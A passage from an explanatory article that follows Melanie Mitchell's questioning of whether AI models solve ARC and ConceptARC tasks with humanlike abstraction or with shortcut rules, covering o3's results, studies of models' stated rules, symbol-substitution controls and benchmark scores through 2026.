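Mitchell called the scores "quite amazing", but her main question was whether o3 had solved the tasks with the kind of abstraction ARC was meant to test. She sees the purpose of abstraction as recognising new situations quickly using familiar concepts, so a system that has grasped a concept should also be able to apply it outside ARC.

Her example of a system that failed this way is a neural network that learned to play Breakout, the Atari game where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Such networks got very high scores, but *Schema Networks* (2017) reports that a trained network did dramatically worse when the paddle was moved up a few pixels. Mitchell took this to mean that it had never learned what a paddle or a ball was, only which arrangements of pixels called for which moves. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning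 Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports an even more extreme case, in which a network that scored over 400 points on the normal game got at most 3 on altered versions. When a rectangle was added to the screen, training that network further worked less well than training a new one from scratch, so what it had learned got in the way.

The Breakout example is a good reason to test o3, but it is weak evidence about o3 itself. The Breakout network had seen only one game, while o3-preview had to find a different rule in each of hundreds of tasks. Training on 300 other tasks can't have taught it fixed responses to these. It could still have found rules that fit the demonstrations for the wrong reasons, as in the earlier example of comparing areas instead of counting squares. Mitchell proposed testing o3 on variations of tasks and examining how it explained its answers. Her group later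 examined its explanations using ConceptARC.

### The tasks o3 failed

Some evidence came within days, when ARC Prize published o3-preview's answers to the 400 public tasks. The model had failed 34 of them. In one of those, the solver only has to draw lines between single blue cells and, if a line crosses a rectangle, turn that rectangle blue. Willison was reassured that he could still solve it.

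Mitchell recommended the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar's analysis of the failures. His follow-up, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on small tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,024, so a model that becomes able to handle tasks of that size will suddenly solve many more, even if its reasoning has improved only modestly. People's success rates, which he took from LeGris and colleagues, don't depend on size in this way. o3 did better than the average person on the small tasks and worse on the largest.

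Bober-Irizar also experimented directly with 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved on its first try. He enlarged them by duplicating every row and column. The rules stayed much the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. He blames the format, because the model reads a grid as one long string of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In several of its failures, o3 clearly used the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

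This complicates Mitchell's question. If o3 lost some tasks to bookkeeping, its score understates its grasp of the concepts. The low scores of earlier models would likewise understate theirs, making the leap to o3 look larger than it was. But o1-mini's failure on enlarged grids also resembles the Breakout result, since a person who understands a rule can usually still apply it when the picture doubles in size. He had no access to o3, so he couldn't repeat the experiment on it.

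### Her wishes for a new benchmark

Mitchell ended by listing what a successor to ARC should have. She wanted a larger private set of tasks, and either stricter limits on running time and cost or separate categories for different amounts of computation. She also wanted a way to measure how far an ability generalises, first to variations of the same task, then to other tasks built on the same concept, as in ConceptARC, and finally to the same concept in other domains and in situations of varying complexity. She still worried about Goodhart's law, and she thought AI researchers had yet to find a way around it.

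ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, met only some of these wishes. ARC Prize now reports the cost of each result next to the score. The new test sets are also equally hard for people to within a percentage point, which fixes a problem that had confused comparisons on ARC. But the semi-private set has only 120 tasks, so the margins of error have hardly changed. On generalisation, its makers did the opposite of what was wanted. They treated two tasks as redundant if they judged that a single program could probably solve both, and they made sure the final tasks didn't overlap. That makes it harder to prepare for the test, but it also removes the variations that would show whether a solver had grasped a concept or only found one solution.

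On the new tasks, competitors still used the methods that had disappointed Mitchell. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team built on the ARChitects' test-time training, relied heavily on generated data, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set at $0.20 a task.

### The released o3

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored well below the preview on ARC. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model. It accepted images as input, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computation available per question. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though its training data probably included public tasks found online. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores at two settings for reasoning length, and *ARC-AGI-2* has comparable figures for two contest winners.

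| Semi-private sets | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| ARChitects (2024 winner) | 56% | 2.5% |
| 2020 Kaggle winner | 17% | 1.6% |

The 53% is slightly low because o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right, but answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first, so the 82% isn't a usable score. Mitchell's question about the training on ARC tasks can't be settled by comparing the 53% with the preview's 75.7%, since too much else had changed at the same time.

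All four systems score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, and its makers treat scores that low as noise. The benchmark therefore couldn't distinguish o3 from a hand-written search program from 2020, although their scores on ARC are 36 points apart. Chollet and his co-authors designed the ARC-AGI-2 tasks to test deeper reasoning, often by combining several rules or requiring steps that depend on earlier ones. The tasks also use larger grids with more objects, which would lower a language model's score even if the rules were no harder, according to Bober-Irizar's analysis.

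## Testing the rules behind the answers, 2025–2026

In 2025 Mitchell's group studied how the released version of o3 explained its answers. She presented the results on 6 October 2025 in a newsletter post, *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?* Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They last revised the paper in October 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has accepted it.

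### How the study worked

The team gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to three reasoning models from the first half of 2025: o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the grids both as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and as images. The models could use Python in some runs but not in others. The prompt was close to the one ARC Prize had used for o3-preview, but also required the model to state the rule in words.

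Team members then sorted the stated rules by hand. They called a rule correct-intended if it fit the demonstrations and used the concept the task's maker had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fit the demonstrations but relied on a different pattern, or shortcut. An incorrect rule didn't fit the demonstrations.

A shortcut can go unnoticed, as in this invented task. The input is a row of three cells that the model reads as 2 5 8 (red, grey, cyan), and the output is the single cell 5. The intended rule, "take the middle cell", gives 5, but so does the shortcut "take the second-smallest number". If the test row is 5 2 8, the correct answer is 2 and the shortcut wrongly gives 5. If the test row is 1 4 6, both rules give 4, so the score doesn't show which one the model used.

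Sorting rules this way takes judgement. As a check, four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. It is calculated as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%. That is respectable, but two raters still disagreed on roughly one rule in seven.

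Some of the classifications look debatable. In one task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. The team counted this as a shortcut because it is based on which cells touch, not on whether one shape contains another. But "connected to the edge" is close to how a mathematician would define "outside", and a more generous rater might have accepted the rule.

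### Accuracy

| Test grids solved | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People scored 73% on their first attempt (pass@1), according to data from the 2023 ConceptARC study. That study reported a higher figure, 91%, because it allowed three attempts. The models' scores are also pass@1. o3's lead of four points is about the size of the 95% margin of error for 480 grids, so it is safer to call o3 and people level on text.

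Claude lost many points by returning grids in the wrong format. Accepting those answers would raise its text score without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, got only 14.6% on text, even though the team asked it to write out its reasoning first.

### The rules behind correct answers

The team classified all three models' rules for the runs with Python. These are the rules that accompanied correct grids when the input was text:

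| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini | Claude | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Correct-unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Not classifiable | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises it to about 9%. If all of those answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That seems very unlikely, since vague descriptions more often reflect haste, but the data don't rule it out. The 2023 study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so people and models can only be compared on grids they got right.

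Of the 480 grids, o3 solved 363 and Claude 264, but by the team's percentages each stated the intended rule about 275 times. About half of o3's lead came from applying intended rules more reliably, and the other half came from correct answers with shortcuts or incorrect rules.

The shortcuts also lowered o3's accuracy. Its grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Part of this difference may arise because models use shortcuts on harder tasks, but many of the unintended rules also failed on the next grid.

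Many shortcuts used the digits. In a task about above and below, o3's rule depended on which colour had the largest number, and this happened to work in both demonstrations. Others used a rough stand-in for the concept. When a task required finding the bottom shape in a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. The team chose which words to count after reading the rules, so it treats the counts as preliminary.

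Results for single tasks also varied between runs. The team ran 48 of the grids three times, and a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages hardly changed, so the study is better evidence of how often models use shortcuts than of which tasks they use them on.

### Did the models follow their stated rules?

A model might not solve a task the way it says it does. Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the reasoning text a model writes "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside it. The same article describes experiments in which a model performed just as well after researchers replaced its correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones.

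Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each grid matched the one the stated rule would produce. The two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% of o3's text answers. When the grid is correct, a match is only limited evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule and a shortcut can both produce that grid.

The wrong answers are more informative. o3 stated a correct-unintended rule for about 61 of the text grids it got wrong. Only about nine of its text answers failed to match the rules it stated, so at least 50 of those 61 grids must have been exactly what the shortcut would give. Whatever o3 was doing internally, this is good evidence that at least some of the stated shortcuts were real.

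### Symbols in place of digits

Another objection is that the comparison with people was unfair, because the people saw colours and so couldn't have used a rule about the second-smallest number. If they had seen only 2 5 8, some of them might well have thought of it. The team concedes that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that they were challenging that inference. The reply is reasonable, but the 27% and the 7% still partly reflect the different inputs.

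A more direct way to find out whether models depend on the digits is to remove them. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends this sort of control experiment. The post is based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, where she argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop.

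In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as !, ? and &. They left the rules and the grids otherwise unchanged and ran each version twice.

| GPT-5.2, medium effort | Digits | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The average drop was about 14 points on ARC and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. The team concludes that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC tasks, and may have been using numerical shortcuts. The drop is too consistent to be noise, but it could also have other causes. General training data contains far more grids of digits than of punctuation, so models may simply read digits better. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because the input would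 still look like an ordinary grid of numbers.

With symbols, GPT-5.2 still averaged 65% on ARC in a single attempt, while LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 48% on the same tasks with one try. So digits account for some of the model's score but can't account for most of it.

### Performance and competence on images

Psychologists distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A score can overstate competence, as when a student has memorised the answer, or understate it. Mitchell's example of understatement is babies under nine months, who don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the toy still exists, but many later researchers think they do know and either forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

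The models' scores on images appear to understate how often they found the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and the team found such visual errors in almost half of o3's answers.

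The effect of Python also suggests that o3's main trouble was with seeing and drawing. Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the image tasks but solved under 6%. Adding Python raised the share it solved by almost 24 percentage points, but raised the share with the intended rule by only about 10, to 40%. That is still well below the roughly 57% it reached on text, so poor vision also kept it from finding some of the rules.

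This problem is milder in text. o3 solved 80% of the counting grids, where the output is often a single row or column, and people solved 61%. On CleanUp tasks, where the solver has to remove noise and reproduce everything else, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. Bober-Irizar had blamed large grids for many of o3-preview's failures, and grid size may be part of the explanation here. But CleanUp also had one of the highest rates of shortcuts, so output size doesn't fully explain the result.

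### Moving goalposts and old models

One reader of Mitchell's newsletter accused her of moving the goalposts by treating models' failures as proof of her scepticism and their successes as shortcuts. The history doesn't support the strongest version of this charge. She and her co-authors described the shortcut problem in 2023, when the best program solved about half of ConceptARC, and she proposed looking at o3's explanations before anyone in her group had seen them. The image results also favour the models.

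The charge has more force on the question of what would satisfy her. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her what would count as evidence that a model understands. She doubted that there is a single notion of real understanding, and suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding something along many dimensions. Her answer outlines a direction for research more than a test that a model could pass.

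Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, is much harsher about critical studies of AI reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that he would put "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing such papers from the previous summer. He specifically criticized results from Apple, which he attributed to a training quirk that is absent from GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models. He didn't mention Mitchell's study, but the same objection applies to it. o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now far behind the best models, and nobody has published this kind of rule analysis for their successors.

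Bubeck also finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell partly agrees, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which is useful although nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust a model when they can't easily check its answers. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. Nobody could tell from its accuracy alone that it might fail in a clinic that used rulers differently.

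### Five uses of one rule

Mitchell's group has since tested somewhat newer models in a different way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ask whether a model that has solved a task can also use its rule for other purposes. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for answering questions about a concept correctly while failing related ones that anyone who understood it would get right. The model sees a task's usual demonstrations and gets five assignments, each in a new session:

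- Write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- Judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it.
- Invent a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

On the 400 ARC training tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% in the ordinary format. Gemini did best on the five assignments but completed all of them for only 58% of the tasks. The team also wrote 50 new tasks, on which no model completed all five assignments more than 8% of the time.

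Much of this drop comes from having five chances to fail. A model that passes each assignment 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. To check whether variety matters, the team took 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed. Five different assignments exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one assignment five times did so in 20.2%. The evidence that variety matters is thin, because the difference shrinks to 15.0% against 14.4% when the assignment to invent a new pair is left out.

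A comparison between two Chinese models is more convincing. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 in the ordinary format, 73% to 63%, but Kimi completed all five assignments almost twice as often, 39% to 21%. Having five chances to fail can't by itself explain why Kimi came out ahead. The benchmark has no human score. Two or three team members tried each new task in the ordinary format, but no one formally studied how people do on all five assignments, and most people can't write Python.

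### The scores at the end of 2026

Scores on the ARC benchmarks have risen close to the maximum. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3, the successor released in March 2026, the solver has to work out the rules and goal of an interactive environment by acting in it. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that small programs from four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier.

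The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups is itself an example of performance differing from competence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference for an earlier version of the model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to this software. But better memory doesn't reveal how an environment works, and a model that couldn't work out the rules would gain little from it, so the lower score probably understates what the model can do.

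ARC-AGI-3 is a little closer than ARC-AGI-2 to the benchmark Mitchell wanted. ARC Prize reports each setup's results separately. The test also considers how many actions a solver needs, which fits her idea that good abstraction should reduce search. The earlier Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. None of the published scores shows whether a solver can apply one concept across many variations, or whether it found the intended rule. PotARCin partly addresses this by generating new examples of the same task, but it doesn't test the same concept in other tasks or outside grids.

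Mitchell's group could now test the contest winners further, because anyone could run the winning programs offline on new, unpublished variations in the style of ConceptARC. Companies' models are awkward to test on secret tasks, because tasks sent to them are no longer secret.
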